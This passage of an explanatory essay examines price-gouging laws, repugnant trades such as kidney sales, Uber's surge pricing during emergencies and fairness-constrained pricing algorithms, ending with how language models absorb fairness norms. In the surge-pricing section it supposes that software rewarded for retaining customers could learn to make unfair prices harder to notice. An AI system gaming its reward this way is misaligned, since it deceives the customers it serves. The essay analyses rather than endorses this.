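| New York | no figure | cannot be calculated |
| Michigan | no figure; depends on other shops' prices | cannot be calculated |

The software's preferred price of $20 is over the limit in all four states that have one. In Maine and Alabama, the limit is the point above which a seller must justify the price, so a lower price is not guaranteed to be legal. In New York, even $15.60 might be illegal if the shop was exploiting the storm. Michigan's rule compares a shop's price with its competitors' prices, so if every shop in town charged $20, none of their prices would be grossly in excess of the others. In *Slobin v. Henry Ford Health Care* (2002), a Michigan appeal court let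 a patient sue over a fee for copying medical records that was double what 17 nearby hospitals charged, according to a summary by the law firm Horty Springer.

A program with only these ceilings would also block price increases that most people accept. If the supplier's price rose from $5 to $15 during a declared emergency, the software would stop at $16.50 in California, leaving the shop $1.50 a shovel, and in Georgia it would sell at cost. It therefore needs the cost defence too. In Maine, this raises the ceiling to $28.75, which is 15 per cent above the sum of the old price and the extra $10. In California, according to the clause as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, the ceiling becomes 10 per cent above the sum of the seller's cost and its customary markup. That is $27.50 if the customary markup is $10, or $49.50 if it is 200 per cent. Proskauer notes that sellers with more complicated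 pricing may have to work out an average or some other baseline, and this surely applies to a shop whose software changes prices daily.

Most of the price ceilings apply only during a declared emergency. The laws would not have protected the tenant who took a job near home, or the shoppers who wanted the town's only Red Delicious apples. Even in an emergency, they cover only certain goods. California's list of examples includes flashlights, plywood and hammers, but the attorney general says the law is not strictly limited to the listed items, so the developer would have to guess whether it covers snow shovels.

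The software must also account for where and when each law applies. *Price Gouging*, a page from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), listed protections in six counties until 22 June 2026 because of storms the previous December, and in Mono County until 7 June because of a fire. A seller whose program checked this page every morning could still break the law. The attorney general explains that if a fire in San Diego County sends people to hotels in neighbouring Imperial County, the cap protects them there too, so the program would have to determine why demand had risen as well as where.

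In 2026, the legality of a petrol price increase could depend on whether a state had declared an emergency. The Congressional Research Service thought it unclear in May whether the Iran conflict would trigger state laws that require a declaration. Florida's law also excuses increases caused by national or international market trends. Georgia's governor declared an emergency on 28 September, citing "global market volatility", according to the press release in WRGA's *Governor suspends gas sales tax* (2026). 95.5 WSB's *Gov. Kemp suspending state's gas tax, declaring state of emergency* (2026) reported that regular petrol in the state then averaged $4.19 a gallon and diesel $6.24. The order took effect the next day, and the governor later extended it to 30 November, according to the Georgia Consumer Protection Division's *Price Gouging Statute*. Under that order, a filling station could break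 the law by raising its price on 29 September but not by doing so a day earlier. The order used the price just before the declaration as the lawful baseline, which therefore included any excess already in that price.

Fines could at least bring the law into the software's objective. Georgia's range from $2,000 to $15,000 per violation. With plenty of stock, charging $20 instead of $15 after the storm earned the shop an extra $100, so one minimum fine would wipe out the gain from twenty storms. But a program that treated fines as another cost would still charge $20 if it predicted less than one such fine every twenty storms.

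### When the software itself is on trial

Washington State has no anti-gouging statute, so a program built only from its statutes would include no limit on gouging. But the state's Supreme Court has allowed a gouging claim against Amazon. The plaintiffs alleged that during the pandemic they had paid 168 per cent more than the January price for bleach and 469 per cent more for yeast. They also described an automated pricing service that Amazon offers to outside sellers, which keeps their prices in line with competitors'. They argued that if one competitor started gouging, the service would raise other sellers' prices too, and that Amazon could have switched it off.

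In *Greenberg v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Whitener, 2024), the court held that gouging of this kind may be an "unfair" practice under the state's general consumer law. The decision was narrow, because at that stage the court had to assume that the allegations were true. The court refused the plaintiffs' request to declare every increase of 15 per cent or more in an emergency unfair, saying that choosing a percentage is the legislature's job. Where the facts are in dispute, a jury will decide what was unfair. A company selling in Washington therefore has to predict what a dozen or fewer ordinary people will think of its prices, which is close to predicting the norm.

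Newer laws deal with pricing software directly, but they do not define a fair price. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires most businesses to tell a customer when they use that customer's personal data to set a price. A California law from the same year restricts the use of shared pricing algorithms to suppress competition. The hardware shop could comply with both and still charge everyone in town $20, since it uses no personal data and sets its prices alone.

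### Whether the norm does harm

Many economists think these laws hurt the people they are meant to protect. If these economists are right, a machine that learned the norm would learn to do harm. When Hurricane Dorian approached Georgia in 2019, the economist Art Carden told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that limits on gouging "make the problem worse by creating shortages". In the table, more customers go home without a shovel as the ceiling falls, while at $20 the shop has one for everybody willing to pay. *What constitutes price gouging*, from the Empire Center, a New York policy group, adds that high prices discourage hoarding and encourage suppliers to bring in more.

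The point about shortages is weaker when the stock is fixed. If a shop has sixty shovels, sixty people get one whether the price is $15 or $20. The higher price changes which sixty, favouring those who will pay most, who may be the most desperate or just the richest. It would also deter a household from buying three shovels just in case, but so would a limit of one per customer.

Supply is a more serious matter, and a hardware shop in upstate New York is a good test. When an ice storm cut off power there in January 1998, the shop had a single generator in stock and found 54 more in Vermont. It paid $533 each for the smaller model. On Saturday it took orders at $780, which it said included its usual profit margin, and on Sunday it raised the price of those still unsold to $1,190. In *People v. Chazy Hardware, Inc*, published by FindLaw, the judge called the shop's effort commendable but found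 the Sunday price unconscionable. He ordered the shop to refund the difference to 15 customers and pay a $1,500 penalty.

Giberson argues from this case, in *New York State Also Moves Quickly on Price Gougers* on the blog Knowledge Problem, that New York's cost defence covers only costs outside the seller's control. A shop that chooses to pay overtime or hunt for extra stock may therefore be unable to charge for it. That is a fair criticism of the law's wording, but the case supports it less well. The judge accepted the shop's figure of $93.80 per generator for the trip, the Sunday opening and other extras. With these costs and the usual 28 per cent markup, a generator's price came to about $777, which the Saturday price already covered.

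The judge's calculation leaves out risk. The shop sold 50 of the 54 generators, but it might have been left with many more unsold if the power had come back on the Saturday night. The Long Island dealer had made the same complaint about customers who might cancel. Invoices don't record this kind of risk, and a seller who can never earn more than the usual margin has little reason to take it. California's rule for new sellers is even harsher. Someone who starts selling a product after the declaration may charge at most 50 per cent above cost, so a new seller could charge only $7.50 for a shovel that cost $5, while the established shop could charge $16.50.

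Helveston (2024), in *Regulating Economic Opportunism in Postdisaster Markets*, defends the laws and thinks the standard objections are unsound in theory and inconsistent with recent experience. He opens with two brothers in Tennessee who noticed a shortage of hand sanitiser in early 2020. One of them drove 1,300 miles through Tennessee and Kentucky, buying the entire stock of shops along the way. The brothers then listed it on Amazon at several times what they had paid. High prices did prompt effort here, but the effort went into emptying shelves that other people relied on. Under a settlement with the state, the brothers gave away what they had left.

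Helveston also complains that earlier writers rarely checked their arguments against data. But his own evidence is qualitative, and we can't use a story about hoarders to estimate how much more sanitiser factories would have supplied at higher prices. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, investigated petrol prices after Hurricane Katrina and reported in 2006 that higher costs explained the increases, apart from limited instances of gouging. This suggests that a cost defence matters a great deal in practice, but it doesn't establish whether banning the remaining increases would have reduced supply.

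I would not conclude from this dispute that a pricing system is better off ignorant of the norm.

The dispute is about whether people ought to object to such prices, but a shop in New York or Washington has to predict whether they will, regardless of its owner's views. A system that understood the norm could also find ways to increase supply within it. Suppose the hardware shop sells its 60 shovels at $15, one to a customer, and brings in 20 more overnight at a cost of $12 each. It charges $22 for the second batch, which includes its usual $10 profit. Georgia's statute allows this because the extra $7 covers a higher cost, and most of the Canadians accepted higher rents in the building with the costlier foundation. If the first 60 shovels went to customers in random order, about 13 of the 20 who missed out would be willing to pay $22.

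## Studies of trades people find repugnant

When a customer pays $20 for a shovel after a storm, both the customer and the shop have agreed to the price. Economists who oppose anti-gouging laws put a lot of weight on that agreement. Alvin Roth, an economist who won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for redesigning markets such as kidney donation, studies what he calls repugnant transactions, which are trades that other people think should not be allowed even though both parties are willing.

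Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, lists price gouging and ticket scalping alongside slavery, prostitution and the sale of horse meat, though he adds that a milder word such as "unfair" suits some of the entries better. In 1998, Californians voted 60 to 40 per cent to ban restaurants from selling horse meat. The voters didn't want anyone to eat it. Their law has nothing to do with hygiene or cruelty, since it still lets people kill horses and apparently lets them sell the meat as pet food.

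Most questions in the price surveys were about how a seller had treated its customers. Roth's cases show that onlookers may object even when nobody in the trade has a complaint. In France, a man with dwarfism earned his living by letting customers throw him. When towns banned the practice, he sued, arguing that dignity consists in having a job. He lost in France's highest administrative court in 1995 and later before a United Nations committee, and both cited human dignity. A shop that measured only its customers' satisfaction could miss such an objection.

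It is also hard to predict which trades people will object to. Throwing a small person is considered repugnant in many places, but there is a world championship for carrying a small woman over an obstacle course. Paying kickbacks to a company's purchasing agent is a crime, yet business travellers openly keep the airline miles from flights their employers paid for. When Roth and his colleagues redesigned school admissions in Boston, they proposed a procedure that would have let two children swap the priorities they held at their older siblings' schools. Both children would have got a school they preferred, and no money was involved, but the city thought such swaps inappropriate and rejected the procedure.

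### Objections to any payment

Roth separates objections to the level of a price from objections to there being a price at all. People who object to price gouging object to the level, since they accept the sale of shovels at the old price. Many people object to any payment for kidneys. American law has banned such payment since 1984, although the government encourages people to donate.

Kidney exchange shows how much people's repugnance depends on money. If a patient's willing donor has an incompatible blood type, the pair can swap with another pair in the same position, so each patient receives a kidney from the other's donor. Surgeons perform the same operations as they would after a sale, and each donor gives up a kidney in return for something valuable, but exchange provoked no comparable revulsion. It now accounts for about 30 per cent of American kidney transplants from living donors,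 according to a 2026 interview with Roth in Thought Economics.

People who oppose paying for kidneys worry that a price turns the body into an object, that money pressures poor people to sell, and that legal sales would lead to something worse, such as lenders accepting kidneys as collateral. Supporters reply that poor people already take dangerous jobs for money and that the state can regulate a market. Roth points out that most of the supporters' arguments would equally justify selling an arm or a heart for a high enough price.

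A system that had learned about fairness only from price surveys would be badly prepared to judge trades people find repugnant. In those surveys, a seller could nearly always have avoided the objection by charging less. If asked about kidney sales, the system might therefore suggest a fair price, even though many people object to selling kidneys at any price.

### What more transplants can buy

Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, tested whether people would drop their objection to paying kidney donors if payment saved enough lives. In late 2017 they surveyed 2,666 Americans, each of whom read about one of eight payment schemes. The schemes varied in who paid (the patient or a public agency), the form of payment (cash, or benefits such as tuition vouchers) and the amount ($30,000 or $100,000). Respondents then chose five times between their scheme and the existing ban,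 as the assumed number of transplants rose from 19,000 a year, about half the need, to 38,000, all of it.

Average support for payment rose from 57 per cent with no extra transplants to about 70 per cent with enough for everyone. But two-thirds of respondents gave the same answer however many transplants the scheme would produce, with about 21 per cent always opposing payment and 46 per cent always supporting it. Another 18 per cent switched from opposition to support as the number rose. Most of the rest answered in no clear pattern.

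The researchers describe each person's view with a formula. If *Q* is the gain in transplants, the person's approval of the scheme, relative to the ban, is

*U* = Π + ρ*Q*

Here Π is the person's opinion of the scheme itself and ρ is the weight they give to extra transplants. They support the scheme if *U* is at least zero. Someone with a Π of −12 and a ρ of 0.4 would start to support the scheme once it met an extra 30 per cent of the need. With a Π of −40, the same person would require a gain of 100 points, but the largest on offer was 50.

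This is the same kind of sum as *R* − *C*, the reward minus the expected penalty of condemnation that keeps a worker from walking through a vase. It works well for the people who switched. For those who never did, the survey cannot determine Π, because −40 and −4,000 produce identical answers. A system that used −40 would fit the data perfectly, but would then approve the trade as soon as somebody promised a benefit larger than any in the survey. If some of these people would refuse at any benefit, the system needs to store their view as a prohibition, since a large enough benefit would outweigh any finite penalty.

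There is some evidence that the firm opponents meant what they said. The researchers offered each respondent an extra dollar if the respondent let them give a dollar to a foundation. For most respondents, the foundation was one that wants to widen the payments donors may receive. Only 21 per cent of the firm opponents agreed, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The gap is in the expected direction, but turning down the dollar is a weak sign of principle because most of the others refused too.

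A firm objection could still depend on the details of the scheme. The share of respondents who opposed payment at every level ranged from about 10 per cent in one agency-funded scheme to about 30 per cent in one where the patient paid. Support was about the same for a scheme in which the patient paid and the shortage ended (63 per cent) as for one in which an agency paid and there were no extra transplants (64 per cent). The amount paid did not significantly affect support. Respondents mainly worried that direct payment would be unfair to patients, presumably those who could not afford it.

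In *The Morality of Market Exchanges* (2026), the same three researchers analyse organ payments and price gouging together, and suggest that support for such trades depends partly on whether an institution can separate paying suppliers from deciding who gets the goods. A town could separate the two for snow shovels by paying the shop a bonus to bring in more stock while the price stayed at $15. Pricing software that controls only the price could not do this.

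Objections to price surges seem easier to change. In *Is the Price Right?*, respondents compared an unregulated price rise with a price cap for one of four products, such as hand sanitiser or a home treadmill. When the description left out the economic effects, 20.7 per cent accepted the rise, compared with 43.5 per cent when it mentioned the extra supply that a cap would prevent. Seven months later, the researchers gave some of the same people the fuller description, and their answers shifted similarly. A weighted penalty is a reasonable model of these respondents' objections, though more than half still rejected the price rise after reading about its benefits.

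Mentioning that higher production costs had contributed to the price increase raised acceptance by only 4.7 percentage points, far less than dual entitlement would suggest. But those costs explained only part of the increase, so acceptance might be higher when a shop raises its price only to cover higher costs.

### Payments that seem too generous

Most of the pricing evidence concerns sellers who take too much from buyers. *More Money, More Problems?* (Ambuehl, Niederle and Roth, 2015) looked at buyers who pay sellers too much. Respondents imagined sitting on an ethics committee that had to approve or reject an Ebola vaccine trial in 100 women, and the researchers varied the women's pay. A substantial minority considered high pay coercive. These respondents thought it would cause more regret and that more people would be better off without the chance to take part.

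Ambuehl and colleagues explain this with a model in which onlookers judge the trade partly by their own tastes. Suppose an onlooker would hate to test a vaccine. If another woman joins a trial only because the fee is large, the onlooker thinks she is making a mistake. The onlooker doesn't mind a fee too small to change anyone's decision. The American National Bioethics Advisory Commission followed similar reasoning in 2001, when it advised that review boards worried about poor participants could tell researchers to pay them less.

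A system that had learned to favour the weaker party would probably have raised the pay. But low pay can also offend. In a working paper on repugnant markets, Hild and Schmidhäuser found that when the two parties were unequal, low prices increased opposition to the trade because they suggested exploitation.

In *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?*, Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig (2021) asked 1,554 people across two studies to judge 51 trades, including sales of kidneys and of exemptions from jury duty, on 21 characteristics. The answers reduced to five dimensions: moral outrage, a need for regulation, exploitation, unknown risk, and the feeling that the thing traded cannot be measured in money. Two trades could be equally repugnant for different reasons, and so need different remedies. Clear information about risk might reassure people who fear an unfamiliar medical procedure,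 but it would not reassure those who think the buyer is taking advantage of somebody's poverty.

### What people give up to report a gouger

Surveys are a poor guide to how strongly people will enforce a norm, because respondents give up nothing by answering. In *Estimating the Distaste for Price Gouging with Incentivized Consumer Reports*, Holz, Jiménez-Durán and Laguna-Müggenburg (2024) measured how much money people would give up to enforce one. In spring 2020, when masks and hand sanitiser were scarce, they offered 1,391 Americans a choice between an Amazon gift card and having the researchers report a seller to the Department of Justice. Participants knew the seller's price range but not its name, and they could not get a refund or any other personal benefit from the report.

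The goods had cost roughly $6 or $7 before the pandemic. When the seller charged between $7.50 and $10, 78 per cent of participants would give up some money to report it, and 49 per cent would give up at least $5. When the seller charged between $27.50 and $30, the figures were 88 and 62 per cent. About one participant in six failed an attention check, but the price had a larger effect among those who passed.

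These participants were strangers to the seller, so even the motorway shop could be reported by anyone who hears about its prices. Reporting was unusually easy in the experiment because the researchers filled in the form. Far fewer people would go to the trouble in ordinary life.

The participants could also give up a $5 gift card to have the researchers buy masks or sanitiser from a seller and donate them to a hospital. Half of those who would pay to report a seller would also pay for a donation bought from a price gouger. In his blog post *Eduardo Laguna Müggenburg explores the repugnance of price gouging* (2020), Roth considers this one of the experiment's most striking results. These participants wanted both the purchase made and the seller punished, whereas economists often picture repugnance as dividing people into those who want to trade and those who want to stop them. Roth recalls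 a third-hand story of people in North Carolina who queued for expensive ice after a hurricane and applauded when the police arrested the sellers.

Pricing software would learn the wrong lesson from that queue, because its data would show only sales at the higher price. It would need other evidence of whether people approve, such as complaints or reports.

Demand for the goods also affects whether a ban works. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, uses two crimes to illustrate the argument of Roth's later book on repugnant trades, *Moral Economics* (2026). Contract killing is very rare because nobody wants to be murdered, while illegal drugs are a national crisis because users want them and will find a seller. Desperate customers also want shovels and ice, but a ban on gouging need not fail in the same way, because these customers are more willing than drug users to pay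 to have the seller punished.

### Norms with a place and a date

Lending money at interest was once widely considered repugnant. Most of the world now regards it as ordinary business, though many interpreters of Islamic law still forbid it. Indentured servitude, by contrast, was once accepted and became repugnant. Many Europeans paid for their passage to America by signing away years of labour, but American law now forbids such contracts. Roth notes that bankruptcy law reflects both changes. Colonial courts could sentence people to servitude for unpaid debts, and legislators softened the penalties as debt became more respectable and servitude less so.

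Life insurance became accepted despite early objections that it was a bet on someone's death. In 1824, British anatomy teachers bought corpses from grave robbers because the law let them dissect only executed murderers. Today, museum visitors queue to see dissected bodies in artistic poses. Roth concludes that repugnance can last a very long time, but that laws can change quickly once it fades. A single court decision ended Massachusetts's ban on same-sex marriage, although the objection behind the ban was thousands of years old.

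In the laboratory experiments on reference prices, people adjusted their idea of a fair split within minutes. The changes Roth describes took decades or centuries, and they affected which trades people would allow at all. A language model's training text may span such a change, with medieval attacks on moneylenders alongside modern mortgage advice, and the model has to infer which describes the community it is serving.

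Whether people find a trade repugnant depends just as much on where they live. Iran allows payments to kidney donors, and almost every other country bans them. Communities within one country can also disagree. Pope John Paul II told transplant surgeons in 2000 that treating organs as items of trade was morally unacceptable, while the prominent rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach held that someone who sells a kidney to save a life does a good deed.

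The law is an unreliable guide to majority opinion, and a system that read only statutes would misjudge what people think of some trades in both the United States and Britain. Most Americans in the 2017 survey would have replaced the ban on paying donors even if doing so produced no extra transplants. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that British respondents found carbon emissions trading and the sale of permits to shoot rare animals highly repugnant. Both are legal in Britain.

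If a norm is a shared classification, Americans probably don't have one about paying kidney donors. A system that had to answer "OK" or "not OK" would misreport their views either way, and so would one that gave a single acceptability score. The same middling score could describe a town where everyone is mildly uneasy and a town where a fifth of the residents would never accept the trade and most of the others welcome it. A business could expect grumbling in the first town and an organised campaign in the second. To distinguish the two, a system would need to record the distribution of views, including what share of people would change their minds and what would persuade them.

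No experiment appears to have asked language models whether trades people find repugnant should be allowed. The closest, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney, but not whether anyone should be allowed to sell one.

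## Surge pricing and what customer anger teaches an algorithm

Ride-hailing companies have used software much like the hardware shop's for more than a decade. Uber's app matches passengers with drivers, and an algorithm raises the fare when too many people want a ride. This has sometimes made passengers furious, so ride-hailing is a good case for asking whether an algorithm could learn a fairness norm from the people it offends.

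### How a surge multiplier balances a market

In its original form, surge pricing multiplied an ordinary fare based on fixed rates per mile and per minute. Uber keeps its formula private, but an invented example shows the principle. Suppose that at the normal fare 200 people in a district want a ride and 100 drivers are free. Each increase of 1 in the multiplier *m* puts off 40 passengers and attracts 10 more drivers. Supply and demand balance when

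200 − 40(*m* − 1) = 100 + 10(*m* − 1)

which gives *m* = 3. At triple the normal fare, 120 people get a ride and the other 80 give up.

Real multipliers can change quickly. Good Morning America described a group who first requested a car at about 12:10 a.m. on New Year's Day, when the multiplier was 1.7. By the time a driver picked them up at 12:39, it was 5.9. Uber called such rates anomalies and said 60 per cent of its American trips that night were at normal prices.

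The equation has no term for why people want to travel, so two hundred people fleeing a gunman produce the same multiplier as two hundred leaving a concert.

### The Sydney siege and later emergencies

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's central business district, and people rushed to leave the area. CNNMoney (2014) reported that Uber's fares rose to four times their earlier level. KQED relayed a report of a minimum fare of A$100 (US$82), along with the app's message to passengers, "Demand is off the charts!" One Twitter user told the company that they would "WALK" if Uber were the only way home.

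Uber backed down within an hour of its first public message, The Conversation reported. The company made rides out of the district free and refunded passengers who had already paid the higher fares. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2014), Uber said it had capped the surge as soon as it became aware of the situation. But eight days later, in *An Apology* on Uber's website, Curran (2014) conceded that the company had not stopped surge pricing immediately and called this "the wrong decision."

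RTÉ reported that drivers still earned the higher rates while passengers travelled free. Uber paid the difference, which kept the incentive for drivers but removed the charge that people found offensive.

Uber's managers already knew about the norm. The company had faced similar criticism after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and in July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, to limit fares in emergencies. Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* reports that the deal ran for three years and required Uber to announce a national policy. City A.M.'s *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general* reports that the deal capped fares at their normal range over the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said the policy took account of "community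 expectations of affordability during disasters". Neither the agreement nor the national policy covered Australia.

*Uber caps surge pricing during winter storm* (2015) reports that the cap in New York City was 2.8 times the normal fare as a blizzard approached the American Northeast in January 2015. A ride that normally cost $20 could cost up to $56. The cap used Uber's own recent fares as the reference price, so a company that surged often on ordinary evenings would be allowed to charge more in a disaster.

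Uber's staff had to step in again in later emergencies. During the London Bridge attack of June 2017, the company suspended surge pricing nearly an hour after the attack began, as its London manager acknowledged in a report by Fortune (2017). After a shooting on the New York subway in April 2022, it disabled surge pricing near the scene and capped fares across the city. Fortune (2022) describes a 24-hour security centre that flags such events. In all these accounts, people recognised the emergency and overrode the algorithm, and nothing in them suggests that the algorithm had learned to recognise emergencies itself.

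Spain has since put a similar norm into law. After deadly floods in Valencia in October 2024, the government barred companies that use dynamic or personalised pricing from raising prices in response to demand spikes in situations of urgency, risk or need. An early test came on 28 April 2025, when a blackout hit much of the country and stopped trains. Madrid Secreto relayed a journalist's report of a €90 fare from Madrid to the suburb of Alcorcón, normally a €25 trip. The consumer ministry opened an inquiry into passengers' complaints. Breaches could bring fines of up to €100,000 or six times the illicit profit, according to Ministerio de Derechos Sociales, Consumo y Agenda 2030's *Consumo abre una investigación a las plataformas VTC* (2025).

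The size of the price rises is uncertain. The Spanish Eye, citing a radio station, reports that prices in Barcelona rose by 300 per cent at the ride-hailing company Cabify, 116 per cent at Uber and 30 per cent at Bolt. But Ara's *The Ministry of Consumer Affairs is investigating possible price increases for VTCs* (2025) reports that Cabify stopped operating for that whole day. The inquiry was a preliminary step, so it does not establish that any company broke the law.

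### Who gains when fares rise

Uber mainly defends surge pricing by arguing that higher fares bring drivers to the places that need them. In the invented district, the surge lets 120 people travel instead of 100. It also gives the rides to the people willing to pay most for them.

Economists would measure the benefit to passengers as consumer surplus, the difference between the most each person would pay for a ride and what they actually pay. Suppose the normal fare is $20, and at that fare 200 people want a ride but only 100 get one. If chance decides which 100, their rides are worth $7,000 to them in total and they pay $2,000, which leaves a surplus of $5,000. At triple the fare, 120 people get rides worth $10,800 to them, but they pay $7,200, which leaves a surplus of $3,600. Passengers as a group are worse off, even though the surge produced more rides and gave them to people who value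 them more.

The result depends on how drivers respond. If each step in the multiplier attracted 40 more drivers instead of 10, the market would balance at 2.25 times the normal fare, 150 people would travel, and their surplus would be $5,625. The calculation also ignores the time people waste looking for a car at the normal fare. Passengers can therefore gain or lose from a surge, and someone who sees only the fare cannot tell which.

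Evidence from the Philippines casts some doubt on the promise that surge pricing shortens waits. PCIJ, an investigative journalism organisation, collected fares and waiting times for a week from Grab, a large ride-hailing company in South-East Asia. Every ride included a surge fee, and waits were not always shorter when fares were high. But fares rise when cars are scarce and waits are already long, so surges may still attract drivers. A researcher would have to compare similar moments with and without a surge to find out.

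Governments that object to surge pricing have sometimes accepted the argument that it attracts drivers. New South Wales made a deal with Uber after Sydney's trains broke down in March 2023. The NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement* explains that the deal limits surge pricing during serious transport incidents but does not ban it, so that drivers still have a reason to come.

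### How lost customers could teach the norm

An algorithm could in principle learn to keep its prices steady in an emergency without anyone telling it to. If customers leave over prices they consider unfair, breaking the fairness norm reduces future demand and therefore profit.

In the shovel example, charging $20 after the storm earns the shop an extra $100 that day. Suppose it also drives away a tenth of the customers for good. The shop makes $400 on an ordinary day, so losing them costs $40 a day, or $120 over three days. Software scored only on the day of the storm raises the price, while software also scored on three or more later days keeps it at $15 if it has learned to expect the loss.

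Many reinforcement learners have no fixed cut-off and instead give each later day a little less weight than the one before. If each day counts γ times as much as the previous day, the lost customers cost

40(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 40γ/(1 − γ)

This exceeds $100 when γ is above about 0.71. A system that weights tomorrow's profit at 90 per cent of today's would hold the price, while one that weights it at 60 per cent would raise it.

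Such software could also learn the exception for costs, if customers left because of the storm price but stayed when the shop passed on a supplier's increase. Its behaviour would match dual entitlement, although it would have no concept of fairness.

Some evidence suggests that customers would leave. Most of the Canadians who heard about the opportunistic drugstore said they would switch to its competitor. For ride-hailing, the evidence concerns high prices more than unfair ones. Entrepreneur's *Uber and Lyft Got Pricier Last Year* (2026) reports that average American fares on Uber and Lyft rose by 9.6 per cent in 2025, and that 60.4 per cent of 1,000 customers surveyed by the data company Gridwise said they had cut back because of higher prices. People might cut back just as much after a price rise they considered fair.

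### Where the lesson fails

A long horizon helps less when most customers never come back, as at the shop beside the motorway. If three-quarters of the hardware shop's ordinary profit came from people passing through, losing a tenth of the regulars would cost only $10 a day, and the loss would take ten days to cancel the gain from the storm.

Captive customers can't retaliate even if they want to. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) describes Gretchen Forsyth, a legally blind 75-year-old near Las Vegas who relies on Uber and Lyft to reach shops and doctors. She said she felt "trapped" and that the companies were taking advantage of her situation. The two companies have about 95 per cent of the American market, so a passenger who leaves one in anger will usually end up with the other. A program trained only on lost business would learn that people like Forsyth tolerate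 almost any fare, and it would charge the most to the people the norm is supposed to protect.

Past anger has done little visible damage to Uber's business. Consumer Reports puts Uber's annual profit from ride-hailing at almost $2.1 billion in 2019 and nearly $7.9 billion in 2025. The company might have grown faster with fewer scandals, but we can't tell from these figures alone.

The shop's software would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose the shop sells an average of 40 shovels on ordinary days, with random variation of about six either way. If it lost a tenth of its customers, it would sell four fewer a day, and the software would need about ten days of sales to distinguish this from bad luck. With its results scored over the next 250 trading days, the storm price would be a mistake even if it drove away just over one customer in 1,000, but the software would need about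 100,000 days of sales to detect a loss that small.

Even a large drop in shovel sales after a snowstorm might have nothing to do with anger, because most households own a shovel by then. The software could separate the two causes only by raising the price in some storms, holding it in others and comparing sales afterwards. A large chain could do this across its shops in a single winter, but it would have to anger customers in some towns to learn that raising the price was a mistake.

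Uber has far more data than a shop, with nearly 1.7 million ride and delivery trips an hour. But sieges and blackouts are rare, and an algorithm would learn from the thousands of surges on ordinary Saturday nights that passengers complain and then come back. Uber's managers in Sydney needed only a few angry messages to see their mistake, because they already knew what the messages meant.

A program rewarded for keeping its customers could also learn to make unfair prices harder to notice. From about 2016, Uber and Lyft moved to upfront pricing, which shows passengers a single fare for the trip instead of a rate and a multiplier. In March and April 2026, Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers check fares on Uber and Lyft. Volunteers on the same route generally checked within six minutes of one another. Across 30 routes, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups of prices was 42.4 per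 cent. About one in eight advertised discounts appeared to be fake. On one Miami route, 19 of the 24 people promised a discount would have paid within a dollar of the $14.95 quoted to someone with no discount.

Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) replies that these were different trips, because demand, traffic and the supply of drivers change within seconds. It denies personalising fares and says that more than 80 per cent of the original fares in the data it saw were within 5 per cent of the median. Consumer Reports did not control for the supply of drivers, so its figures cannot show why the prices differed, though they do show how hard it is for a passenger to know the normal fare. Uber's app sometimes warns that fares are higher than usual, but passengers can't check this independently. Passengers who can't tell that a price is unfair won't punish it, so the algorithm will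 have no reaction to learn from.

### Algorithms with a fairness rule written in

Some recent pricing algorithms avoid these problems by including fairness as a constraint. They look for the most profitable price the constraint allows, so they treat customers acceptably from the first day, including captive ones. Their designers must decide in advance what fairness means.

*Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures unfairness by how many people give up waiting for a service, as a share of new requests over a recent period. Its pricing system maximises revenue while keeping this share within a set limit. Suppose 100 people a minute request a ride, and each dollar on the fare makes 1 per cent of those waiting give up every minute. If the limit is 20 per cent and 100 people are waiting, the fare can be at most $20. If 200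 are waiting, the same fare would drive away twice as many, so the maximum falls to $10. Ordinary surge pricing would raise the fare as the queue grew. In simulations, the system was fairer and earned more revenue than surge pricing whose fares only ever rise with demand.

*Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) studies fairness between two groups of customers, such as richer and poorer ones. A seller first estimates how each group responds to prices and then chooses the most profitable price for each. A fairness rule can require similar prices for both groups or similar access to the product, and the seller can apply it at either stage. When the groups are of similar size and have paid similar prices in the past, customers benefit more if the seller applies a mild price rule to the estimates and a mild access rule to the choice of prices.

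Neither rule is the same as the norm against gouging. In the shovel example, raising the price from $15 to $20 after the storm reduces the number of people who want a shovel from 80 to 60, so a quarter drop out. When the same increase follows a rise in the supplier's price instead, the number falls from 40 to 20, so half drop out. The table shows what three constraints would allow, using a simplified access rule under which a price rise may turn away at most a third of buyers.

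| Constraint | $20 because of a storm | $20 because of a supplier's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same price for every group | allowed | allowed |
| Turn away at most a third of buyers | allowed | forbidden |
| Dual entitlement | forbidden | allowed |

The access rule gives the wrong answer in both cases by the standards of the Canadian survey respondents. It may still be a good rule for a hospital or a bus network, where access matters more than the seller's reasons for a price.

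A designer could write dual entitlement into the shop's software directly, with $15 as the reference price. Finding a reference price is harder for a ride-hailing company. Uber told Consumer Reports that nobody can establish a true baseline price on its platform. M. Keith Chen, an economist who helped create Uber's surge algorithm, said the volunteers' data did show a baseline. Uber had also agreed to calculate a baseline from 60 days of its own fares for its emergency price cap in New York.

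## Language models asked to judge fairness

Uber's algorithm works from ride requests, available drivers and fares. A language model's training text probably includes what passengers wrote about Uber's fares after the Sydney siege, the company's apology, and the replies of economists who thought the passengers were wrong. The model could learn a good deal about fair prices from such text, without having to lose customers over its own prices, and researchers can test what it has learned by asking it questions.

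### How text prediction can absorb a norm

Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next piece of text. Suppose 100 comments in its training data begin "They put shovels up to $20 the morning after the storm, which is", and that 70 go on to call the price a disgrace while 30 call it supply and demand. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that came next. If it gives the "disgrace" ending a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

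−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* is 0.7, so the model does best by matching how often people condemn the price.

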